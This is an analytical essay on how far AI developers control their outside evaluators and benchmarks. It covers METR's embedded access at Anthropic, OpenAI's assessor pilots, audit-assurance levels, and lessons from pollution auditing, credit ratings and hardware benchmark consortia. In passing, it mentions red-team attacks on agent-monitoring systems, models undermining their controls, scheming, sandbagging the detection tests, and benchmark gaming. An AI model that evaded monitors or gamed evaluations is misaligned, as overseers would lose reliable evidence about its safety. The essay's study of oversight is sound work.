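Access to a developer's unreleased models is harder for an evaluator to replace than the developer's money. METR, a non-profit that studies AI agents, takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from these companies. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. If a developer ended the free credits, METR could presumably pay to use that company's public models. It couldn't buy access to an unreleased model, so refusing developers' money removes only part of their leverage.

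The timing of access matters too. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company while staff are still developing and using it. It cites a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, that arose much earlier in development than any final test. It also argues that testing the model alone can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every agent it runs. Apollo Research benefits from wider access because it wants to do this work, but its point about monitoring is hard to dispute.

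Developers also usually choose the evaluator, which can help them even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators each have a 30 per cent chance of judging a borderline agent unsafe, and their errors are independent. A developer that picks one in advance faces a 30 per cent chance of an unsafe verdict. If it can privately consult all three and publish only the most favourable report, the chance falls to 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. Developers gained the same advantage by testing many private variants on Arena.

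### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and desks, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

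Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, a consultancy. These evaluators get less access than METR and have narrower rights to publish. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition better than the operational one, since its team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's machines. A consultancy could have the opposite problem if it also earned money by helping clients adopt Claude.

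Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits the team's daily work but not its legal position, because bank examiners answer to a regulator and the bank can't dismiss them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

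The first test of the redaction terms came within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the predefined categories in its announcement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers catch up.

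METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and used it to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check METR's reasoning. This matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

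A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December (White, 2026). White declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, which include an estimate that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

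Commercial secrecy is a plausible reason for the redactions, since any rival would value a description of how a company doubled its rate of progress. An earlier METR exercise fits that explanation. *METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Redactions may therefore depend heavily on the subject.

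The November report was a weak test of Anthropic's willingness to be embarrassed, though, because news that a company's research has sped up will impress investors as well as worry some readers. A finding that Anthropic had ignored its own safety rules would test the agreement better.

Some evidence suggests that METR publishes unwelcome findings. In March 2026 it reported that one employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research, another safety group. So small teams with friends at the company can still find and report faults, contrary to the strongest version of Gyges's argument. But developers also want to fix vulnerabilities, and METR has less leverage when a developer would rather not act.

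### OpenAI's four pilots

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that examines the inner workings of models). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common rules. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The rules also cover disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", which limit staff moves between the assessor and the company.

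Two of the assessors have described their own pilots in some detail, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They differ a good deal from the METR arrangement:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
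| Subject | Anthropic's models and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Access | Similar to an internal risk team's | Set by the agreed scope | Set by the agreed scope |
| Limits on publication | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions and delays | Redactions and delays |
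| Who admits the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |

METR refuses money from both companies. This is unusual, because an evaluator without large donations may have to accept fees from the developers it assesses. Dave and colleagues note that such payments can create a conflict of interest.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that the company would give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says it is honouring a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.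 Mowshowitz finds this explanation plausible and hopes the pilots will lead to the wider access Altman pledged.

A narrow scope is reasonable for a first attempt. Transluce, for example, doesn't need to see everything at OpenAI to judge a set of tests. But a narrow scope makes it harder to follow up on unexpected findings. If Transluce noticed in the test records that OpenAI's monitoring had missed an agent's misbehaviour, the monitoring system might be outside its scope. OpenAI would then have a say in whether Transluce could investigate, whereas an employee with broad access could just check the system.

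OpenAI also has a good reason to want delays, since it may need time to fix a security hole before outsiders read about it. But even a short delay can matter commercially. Suppose an assessor finishes its report on 1 March, OpenAI launches the agent on 15 March and the report comes out after a 30-day delay. For about two weeks, customers would be deciding whether to use the agent without seeing the report. A rule that delays only the dangerous details and lets the assessor publish its overall verdict at once would avoid most of this problem.

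Apollo Research considers it essential that its terms with a developer let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency". METR used a very similar right at Anthropic. Granting this right is a small concession for a developer, and it keeps a restricted assessment from looking like a full one. However, it helps only those who read the explanation, and a launch announcement may mention only that an outside body tested the model.

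Apollo Research has another difficulty, because it has already worked with OpenAI to stress-test methods meant to stop models from scheming, which means secretly working against their developers. Its team may now have to judge methods that colleagues helped to test. The earlier work makes Apollo Research better informed, but probably also a little less likely to conclude that the methods don't work.

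### What evaluators and developers propose

Third-party evaluators have proposed their own minimum conditions, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025 as AEF-1. According to Dave and colleagues, the conditions cover access to the model, contingent pay and recusal. METR's *Careers* page lists METR among the contributors to AEF-1.

Contingent pay is a fee that depends on the result, such as a bonus if the agent passes. It is the most obvious way to buy a verdict and the easiest to forbid in a contract. But the hope of being hired again can have much the same effect, and a clause about a single fee cannot remove that hope. Recusal means that an evaluator steps aside because of a conflict of interest. It would clearly apply to someone who owned shares in the developer, but less clearly to the friendships that worry Gyges or to Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI. The field is so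 small that a strict rule on friendships might leave nobody qualified to do the work.

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) looks at the question from the developers' side. It describes how the industry group's members use outside assessors, for three purposes. If an airline's agent had already done well in its developer's own tests, the assessors might do any of the following:

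| Purpose | What the assessors would do with the airline agent |
|---|---|
| Confirmation | Rerun the developer's tests, or check whether its reasoning supports its conclusions |
| Robustness | Design their own tests, or try to trick the agent into breaking the rules |
| Supplementation | Supply airline experts or extra staff that the developer lacks |

These kinds of third-party assessment differ greatly in independence. Assessors who rerun a test may find a broken grader, but the developer has already decided what to measure. Assessors who supply extra staff work more like contractors. Assessors have the most freedom in the robustness work because they choose the method. OpenAI uses this approach for some of its pre-release testing, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, outside teams examined areas including long periods of autonomous work and attempts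 to escape oversight.

The Forum's report offers practical advice that evaluators could use. It suggests rerunning results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold, where a small error matters most, and reviewing a test's design early, before the developer has committed itself. But the Forum leaves the main decisions to developers, which engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A developer might sincerely believe that this means a late, brief assessment. The Forum is right that outside assessments can't replace internal ones, since only staff are present every day, but that doesn't explain why the developer should decide how deeply outsiders may look.

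In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving auditors much more control. Auditors would define their own measures and could widen the scope when a problem appears, while companies would get a chance to correct factual errors. Auditors and companies would have to disclose financial ties, and anyone who moved between them would have to wait before working on an audit. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

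Its main contribution is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. AAL-1 matches best practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all leading developers. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole company as well as a single model. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

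The scale is useful because "independently audited" can describe very different audits. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, though the level also depends on how much METR can verify for itself. The levels describe what auditors see, not what they publish. METR may have examined Anthropic's evidence quite thoroughly in November, but outsiders could see little of it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the audited company's board, and sometimes a regulator, should get the full report even if the public gets a redacted one. A parliamentary committee is not a regulator and may be worse at keeping secrets, but the Commons committee had no obvious regulator to ask instead.

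Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI. These organisations would gain from a law or purchasing rule that required audits, just as developers gain from the Forum's looser approach. But the paper also recommends a body that would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, which would limit that gain. The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies.

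### Why access is not evidence

All these proposals focus heavily on access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the objection in its title and discusses how to make sure the new access produces useful results. An evaluator can read all of a developer's documents and still learn little if it has no sound way to test what it wants to know.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system and that results are hard to compare if everyone uses different methods, according to EconoTimes. Agents are even harder to test, because an evaluator that examines only the model will miss the effect of the scaffold, which was large on CORE-Bench.

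Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature. An auditor of company accounts checks definite claims against established rules, but AI companies seldom make definite claims about safety, and no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A model may even have learned to do well on the tests that are supposed to detect this. Cotra therefore wants the evidence about risk to be public, so that other researchers can argue over it and improve the methods.

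This argument applies to METR's November assessment. If the methods were settled, readers could reasonably accept a competent evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence, as they do with an audited balance sheet. Redactions are most harmful when the evidence has several plausible interpretations, because readers must then trust the evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which the developer would make specific safety claims and the evaluator would try to show whether each was true. For example, an evaluator with the right access could disprove "Our monitoring covers every agent that can change production code" by finding one exception, whereas "We monitor our agents" is too vague to check. Testing such claims won't settle whether an agent has dangerous aims, but the two attacks on monitoring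 systems show that evaluators can get clear answers to concrete questions within a few weeks. Apollo Research adds that the work may achieve little if developers ignore the findings when making decisions.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Nobody has tested experimentally whether AI evaluators become more honest when developers stop choosing or paying them. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to have their pollution audited every year. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 factories, over two years:

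| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Re-checks | None that an auditor needed to fear | Engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

The researchers also had engineers measure pollution at factories in the usual system to check the honesty of the auditors there. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were altering them to protect their clients.

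Under the reformed system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones doesn't fully explain the improvement. The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would make a factory in the middle of the ranking cleaner than about 58 per cent of the others.

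Re-checking even a fifth of the readings puts an auditor who falsifies several at considerable risk. If an auditor falsifies three readings, the chance that an engineer will repeat at least one of them is 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³). With ten false readings, the chance is 89 per cent.

The experiment is strong evidence that the whole package worked, but it can't show how much each part contributed, because the treated factories got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together. A policymaker who copied only the central payment couldn't count on the same result.

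### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, are a larger example, though not a randomised experiment. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so for several years issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid Standard & Poor's, and both agencies rated many of the same bonds.

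*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Standard & Poor's ratings with those of Moody's, which began charging issuers first. While investors were still paying Standard & Poor's, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Once it charged issuers too, in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred among bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring high fees. Standard & Poor's might have had other reasons to raise its ratings, but they would have to explain why the rise occurred among those bonds.

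Both agencies depended on investors' trust, but payment evidently still affected their ratings. AI evaluators often rely on reputation in the same way.

### What would carry over to AI

Random assignment would help with AI too, because it prevents a developer from shopping for a favourable verdict. In the earlier example of three evaluators, a lottery would raise the chance of an "unsafe" verdict from 2.7 back to 30 per cent. But Gujarat had many auditors who could do roughly the same job. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can assess leading AI models, and their skills differ. An expert in biological weapons can't replace one who studies the inner workings of models, so a lottery for some kinds of assessment might have only one or two candidates.

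A central pool seems easier to set up. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and a separate board would hire the evaluators. Someone other than the developers would need to appoint that board. METR's $71 million in commitments suggests that donors can already pay for much of this work, although an evaluator funded by donations needs to keep its donors happy rather than developers. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of evaluators inside AI companies. Its experience will be useful, but it has an obvious interest in how strict the rules for its own evaluators are.

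Re-checks are the most promising idea to borrow but the hardest to carry out. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare them with a legal limit, but an agent may behave differently from one attempt to the next or notice that it is being tested, and there is often no agreed limit. A second evaluator could still examine the same evidence and check whether it reaches the same conclusion. This would be especially useful for METR's redacted findings, because the second team could see the redacted material under the same confidentiality rules without Anthropic having to publish it. Somebody other than Anthropic or METR should choose the team, which should review a random sample of assessments as well as the controversial ones.

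Developers can fairly object that letting in more people makes a leak more likely, which could give a rival valuable research or help someone steal a model. Gujarat's factories had much less reason to raise this objection. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A second team might therefore have to work on the developer's premises and machines, as METR's six employees do.

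The largest difference is legal. Gujarat's factories had to undergo audits, and the regulator could punish the worst polluters, which probably explains why the dirtiest factories cut their pollution most. Anthropic and OpenAI admitted their evaluators voluntarily. Either company could decline to renew the arrangement if it disliked a report, and a central pool of money wouldn't restore the evaluators' access.

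## How benchmark governance can limit developer control

An outside evaluator who works in a developer's offices depends on that developer's consent. Benchmark organisers are in a stronger position because they own the tasks and can set conditions for getting an official score. They have to decide who may see the tasks, who votes on the rules, who checks the results and who pays.

Publishing a benchmark's tasks, as τ-bench does, lets outsiders correct them but also lets developers train on them. Keeping tasks private, as FrontierCode does, prevents both.

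### Open procedures and secret tasks

Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the live tasks secret and publishing the procedures: who governs the benchmark, how it chooses experts, how it tests for contamination and when it retires a task. They support this with an equation for how a benchmark's validity changes from one period to the next:

next validity = (1 − δ) × current validity + A

Here δ is the share of validity that the benchmark loses in each period, and A is the validity its builders add by renewing it. In the model, publishing live tasks makes them easier to train for, which raises δ and lowers validity. Publishing the procedures makes the builders more accountable, which raises A and therefore validity. Independence from developers also raises A.

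Both results follow from the assumptions, because Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of each effect and leave out anything that might work the other way. For example, nobody in the model reads a published task and reports that its answer is wrong.

Suppose a benchmark has a validity of 100 and its builders add 10 points a year. Its validity falls by 10 per cent a year if the tasks are secret and by 30 per cent if they are public. The secret version stays at 100, while the public one drops to 80 in the first year. If outsiders' corrections add 20 points a year to the public version, it also stays at 100, and if they add more, publication is the better choice. Publication may well have been better for τ-bench, since nearly half of its original airline tasks had known faults. Once outsiders have found most of the faults, though, publication mainly helps developers train their agents.

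Open procedures can help developers too. A detailed guide to how experts write the tasks would let a developer commission thousands of imitations. The advice to publish them still seems sensible, because a reader who can't see the tasks has little else to judge the benchmark by. Esposito and Zhang would also require companies that cite a score as proof of regulatory compliance to disclose how hard the tasks are, whether anyone has tested for contamination, the credentials and pay of the experts who wrote the hardest tasks, and the date of the last substantial update.

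### A simulation of secret tests

Secrecy may have side effects that a single equation can't show. Dave and colleagues looked for them by running their simulated AI market for 40 months. The market includes developers, their customers, an evaluator that publishes scores, media that report on them, a regulator that reacts to incidents and four kinds of funder. In some runs, a language model makes the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders, while in the others every decision follows fixed rules.

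Each developer has a level of ability in six areas, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. The 13 benchmarks each weight these areas differently, as do the groups of customers. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matches best. They then compared markets where all benchmarks were public, all were secret, or some were public and others secret.

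With Claude Sonnet 4.6 making the decisions, secrecy narrowed the gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks. It widened the gap on the other three, Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning, in all ten pairs of runs. With fixed rules and 50 pairs of runs, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks. The changes seem small. In a check that randomly assigned eight of the 13 benchmarks to be public, three to be partly secret and two to be wholly secret, the gap narrowed by 0.013 to 0.017 per benchmark on a 0-to-1 scale. Dave and colleagues treat sizes like these as products of their settings, not as predictions about real markets.

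The gap sometimes widens because the secret version of a benchmark weights the six areas slightly differently from the public version. Clinical Reasoning mostly tests knowledge, but its secret version shifts some weight to reasoning. Developers in the simulation are better at reasoning, because the 13 benchmarks together reward it more. Suppose a model scores 70 for reasoning and 50 for knowledge. Its total is 57 if reasoning counts for 35 per cent and knowledge for 65 per cent, but 60 if they count equally. Customers are no better off, so the score, which already overstated the model's benefit to them, now overstates it by three more points.

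The finding is therefore more about weights than secrecy. When the secret benchmarks kept the public weights, each gap widened in 40 to 70 per cent of runs, which is close to chance. In the runs with fixed rules, rescoring the same abilities under different weights accounted for at least 93 per cent of the change, so secrecy hardly affected what developers built. The simulation uses the difference in weights to represent both memorised answers and training for the test, and can't separate the two. The instructions also didn't suggest that the simulated developers target the secret tests, which a real developer might do.

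The exceptions also depend on the set-up. With a different opening set of benchmarks, Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the runs with fixed rules. If only the most safety-minded customers count, four of the 13 benchmarks switch between narrowing and widening. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and they haven't tested whether any real benchmark has this problem. Organisers could check for it with little effort. If they promise that a customer-service benchmark has equal shares of refunds, bookings and complaints, its secret tasks should have equal shares too.

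### What happened when computer makers judged one another

Computer makers have judged their own products under common rules since the 1980s, with mixed results. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) recounts how companies that sold systems for bank transactions used to claim records on loosely defined tests, often after dropping a test's key requirements. In 1988 eight companies formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to end this. Shanley worked for the TPC, but the history includes several unflattering episodes.

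TPC's *Bylaws* (2023) give each full member one seat on the board. Non-profits, universities and governments can join as associate members, who attend meetings but can't vote. Most decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, but a simple majority is enough to find that a result broke the rules. If that finding also needed two-thirds, just over a third of the board could protect a friendly company.

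To publish a TPC result, a company runs the test itself, writes a full report on how it ran the test and gets a certified auditor to approve the result. TPC's *Disclosure Requirements*, which cover one of its older benchmarks, then give any member company 60 days to challenge the result. A technical board investigates and the members vote. TPC's *Who We Are* lists only one auditor, perhaps because candidates must complete an exam, an interview and an apprenticeship (TPC, 2024).

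The auditors date from a scandal in 1993. The Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused the database company Oracle of adding an option to its software solely to raise its TPC scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, and Shanley concedes it had a point. The TPC never ruled on the accusation, but within months it banned "benchmark specials", features that improve a test result without helping real customers, and decided to certify auditors. Oracle withdrew all its results by October 1994 and never tested the option against the new rule.

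A similar ban would suit agent benchmarks. A scaffold that recognised τ-bench's airline policy and loaded instructions written for the 50 airline tasks would be a benchmark special, but a memory improvement that also helped real airlines would not. Many cases would be harder to judge, so somebody should rule on them.

The TPC's checks can be slow. Microsoft executives had used a record result in presentations for five months when the TPC found that the result broke the rules, according to a *ComputerWorld* report on Linux Today. The TPC refused to say who had challenged the result. Confidentiality protects a small company that challenges a large one, but it also hides any commercial motive for the challenge.

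Companies can also bypass the official process. BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) reports that the TPC accused Nvidia of altering a test and publishing the results without officially submitting them. Nvidia had claimed to be 37 times faster than the previous record holder. Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said it was working with the TPC to submit official results.

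Competitors who monitor one another may still accept a test that makes all their products look better. In 1990 the makers of servers and databases won approval for a second benchmark, TPC-B, which left out the network and the users' terminals. Opponents within the TPC warned that this would make systems look faster and cheaper than they were. Supporters thought TPC-B better represented what their own customers used. Users and market analysts never accepted TPC-B the way they had accepted the first benchmark, and companies published fewer than half as many results on it as on the first.

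### SPEC and MLPerf

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) runs the main test of server processors. Its members include researchers and many of the companies whose products it measures, such as AMD, Intel and Nvidia, according to heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years*. The consortium chooses real programs, such as a database engine, and measures how fast a computer runs them.

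Benchmark results depend heavily on the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. SPEC therefore has two kinds of result. For a "base" result, the tester must use the same compiler settings throughout. A "peak" result allows more tuning, including adjustments based on a trial run of the program. The nearest equivalent for agents is the proposal to publish one score with a standard scaffold and another with the developer's own scaffold.

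SPEC's rules didn't prevent a serious case of gaming. SPEC (2023) ruled that a compiler had used advance knowledge of one test program and its data to speed up that program in a way that would seldom help elsewhere. The compiler was Intel's, and after an internal audit SPEC attached the ruling to about 2,600 results that had passed its checks, according to TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*. SPEC will not publish any more results that use this optimization, but it keeps the old ones on file with the warning. This is better than deleting them, because a buyer who relied on one can find out what was wrong with it.

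MLPerf applies similar ideas to the computers that train and run AI models. It is run by MLCommons, a consortium whose members include chip makers and cloud companies. Companies that submit results review one another's submissions before publication. In the "closed" division, everyone runs an equivalent model so that differences in results come from the machines. The "open" division allows other models. The rules also forbid systems that detect the benchmark and behave differently. MLPerf mostly measures speed, which is much easier to agree on than whether an agent handled a customer well.

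### Why Euro NCAP is different

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) crash-tests cars and gives them star ratings. Its members include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups. It consults car makers on technical matters, and they pay for many of the tests, but they have no vote. Euro NCAP sets the criteria and publishes the ratings. It also chooses the cars, which stops a maker from sending in one it has specially strengthened.

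An agent evaluator could do much the same by opening an ordinary customer account. That would have exposed the difference between the Llama 4 version that Meta entered on Arena and the one it released. But most leading agents run on their developers' computers, unlike a car, which stays with its buyer. The developer therefore receives every task the evaluator sends and could change the agent during the test.

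Makers can also design for the test even when the evaluator is independent. Euro NCAP publishes its procedures in detail, so engineers can strengthen the parts of a car that the test will hit. That still protects drivers in similar crashes, but an agent that has memorised the answers to 50 airline tasks gives its users no comparable benefit.

### Rules for agent benchmarks

Six rules follow fairly naturally from these cases and from the problems that agent benchmarks have already had:

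| Rule | What it would prevent | Main cost | Who does something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose who pays and who has seen the tasks | Hidden conflicts, as with FrontierMath | Sponsors who want secrecy may leave | Epoch AI, since FrontierMath |
| Limit developers' votes | Tests that flatter every developer | Outsiders' time and travel | Euro NCAP, where makers have no vote |
| Have a third party run secret tasks | Memorising the tasks | Fewer people can find faults | Scale AI, though it also sells data to developers |
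| Publish every submitted result | Picking the best of many attempts | Developers may submit less | SPEC |
| Renew the tasks on a schedule | Saturation, and retirement at a time that suits one developer | New tasks, and scores that are hard to compare | Euro NCAP |
| Use public or pooled money | Dependence on one developer | Taxes or levies, and political pressure | The British government, which funds Inspect |

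Disclosure is the easiest of these measures, and benchmark organisers have little excuse for omitting it. Knowing who has access to a benchmark's problems and solutions is at least as useful as knowing who funded it. Readers who knew that OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's solutions could have treated OpenAI's score with more caution, regardless of who paid for the problems. Organisers should put these disclosures next to the score, because few buyers will look for them in a contract or an appendix.

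#### Voting

A limit on developers' votes works only if the outsiders turn up. Suppose a board has 12 members, four of them from developers, and needs two-thirds of the votes cast. The other eight can pass a stricter rule even if every developer objects. But if one of the eight misses the meeting, the vote is seven to four, or 64 per cent, and the rule fails. Since attending costs a charity more than it costs a developer, the board should pay outsiders' expenses and let them send deputies.

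The board also has to decide who counts as a developer. Under the TPC bylaws, a parent company and its subsidiary share one seat, but a company in which the parent owns half or less can have its own seat. The same rule would leave a large loophole in AI. Dave and colleagues cite Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic as cases in which cloud companies provide computing in return for shares. A limit on votes should therefore treat large investors as part of the developer.

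Excluding developers from governance altogether, as Euro NCAP does with car makers, would be simpler. This would probably work for an established benchmark with a budget for its own experts. A new benchmark may need developers' engineers to explain why agents fail, but the engineers can do that without having a vote.

#### Secrecy and published results

The evaluator needs to protect secret tasks from the developer whose agent is taking the test. It can bar the developer by contract from storing the tasks, but it can't easily check compliance. It is safer to assume that tasks leak slowly and to replace them before they leak too far.

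Replacing tasks also lets outsiders find faults. Suppose a benchmark has 400 secret tasks, and every three months its organisers retire 100 at random, publish them and add 100 new ones. If outsiders find that 25 of the retired tasks are faulty, the fault rate among the 300 that remain secret is probably between 15 and 35 per cent. Readers can then judge roughly how far to trust the current scores. The organisers must choose at random, because if they retired the tasks they already doubted, the remaining tasks would seem more faulty than they are.

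Requiring every submitted result to be published does less to prevent selective reporting when developers have their own copies of the test. SPEC publishes all the results that its members and other licensees submit, but a chip maker can run the programs privately a hundred times and submit only the best result. If the test is secret, a developer can't get a score without submitting, so the organisers know about every attempt and the publication rule covers them all.

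Developers can fairly object that publishing private scores early could reveal an unreleased product. The organisers could wait until the launch, then publish all the results and the number of attempts. Arena hasn't agreed to publish private scores, even in principle.

Selling extra attempts could make the problem worse. Dave and colleagues simulated an evaluator that charged developers for extra submissions and gave paying developers early information about new benchmarks. The average gap between scores and satisfaction widened by 0.011 in one run with a language model and by 0.008 in another. Two runs can't establish the size of the effect, but one would expect the gap to widen when developers can buy more chances at a lucky score.

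#### Renewal

Even an honestly obtained score can become less informative as companies learn the test. The best result on the TPC's first benchmark was eventually 111 times the earliest one. Shanley accepts that real computers had not improved nearly that much, and attributes part of the rise to companies learning from one another how best to run the test.

The schedule for replacing a benchmark has to match how fast the products change. SPEC (2026) replaced its 2017 processor suite after nine years. Agent benchmarks would need replacing sooner, since SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months and its recommended successor less than a year. A fixed date also prevents developers from having a test retired just as a rival catches up. The organisers would still need a way to act early if they found a serious fault.

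Frequent renewal takes a lot of expert work. FrontierCode required more than 40 hours of work per task. At that rate, the benchmark that adds 400 tasks a year would need 16,000 hours of expert work, or nearly eight people working full time. The organisers would also have to run some agents on both the old and new tasks, so that readers could tell whether a higher score came from a better agent or an easier test.

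#### Money

Esposito and Zhang want governments to fund testing through institutes like NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and want those institutes to have legal protection from the companies whose models they test. Stable public money would suit the dull work of checking and replacing tasks, which earns researchers little credit. But governments have their own interests. NIST's centre for evaluating AI also has the job of promoting American technology, so an institute would need protection from its own government as well as from developers.

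Pooled funding from developers is easier to arrange. Four developers and a non-profit already share the cost of Terminal-Bench's leaderboard runs. If four companies pay equal shares, one that leaves in anger removes only a quarter of the budget. The companies could still agree among themselves that a test is too strict, so paying into the pool shouldn't buy a vote, unlike at the TPC, where membership dues do.

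Fees could cover much of the cost. TPC charges members $1,250 and non-members $2,500 to file a result on its larger benchmarks. Companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions, on running TPC tests, so developers could probably afford a much higher fee. If an agent benchmark received 200 submissions a year at $10,000 each, it would earn $2 million. However, charging per submission would give its organisers a reason to welcome repeated attempts by the same developer. A flat annual fee, with free entry for universities, would avoid that.
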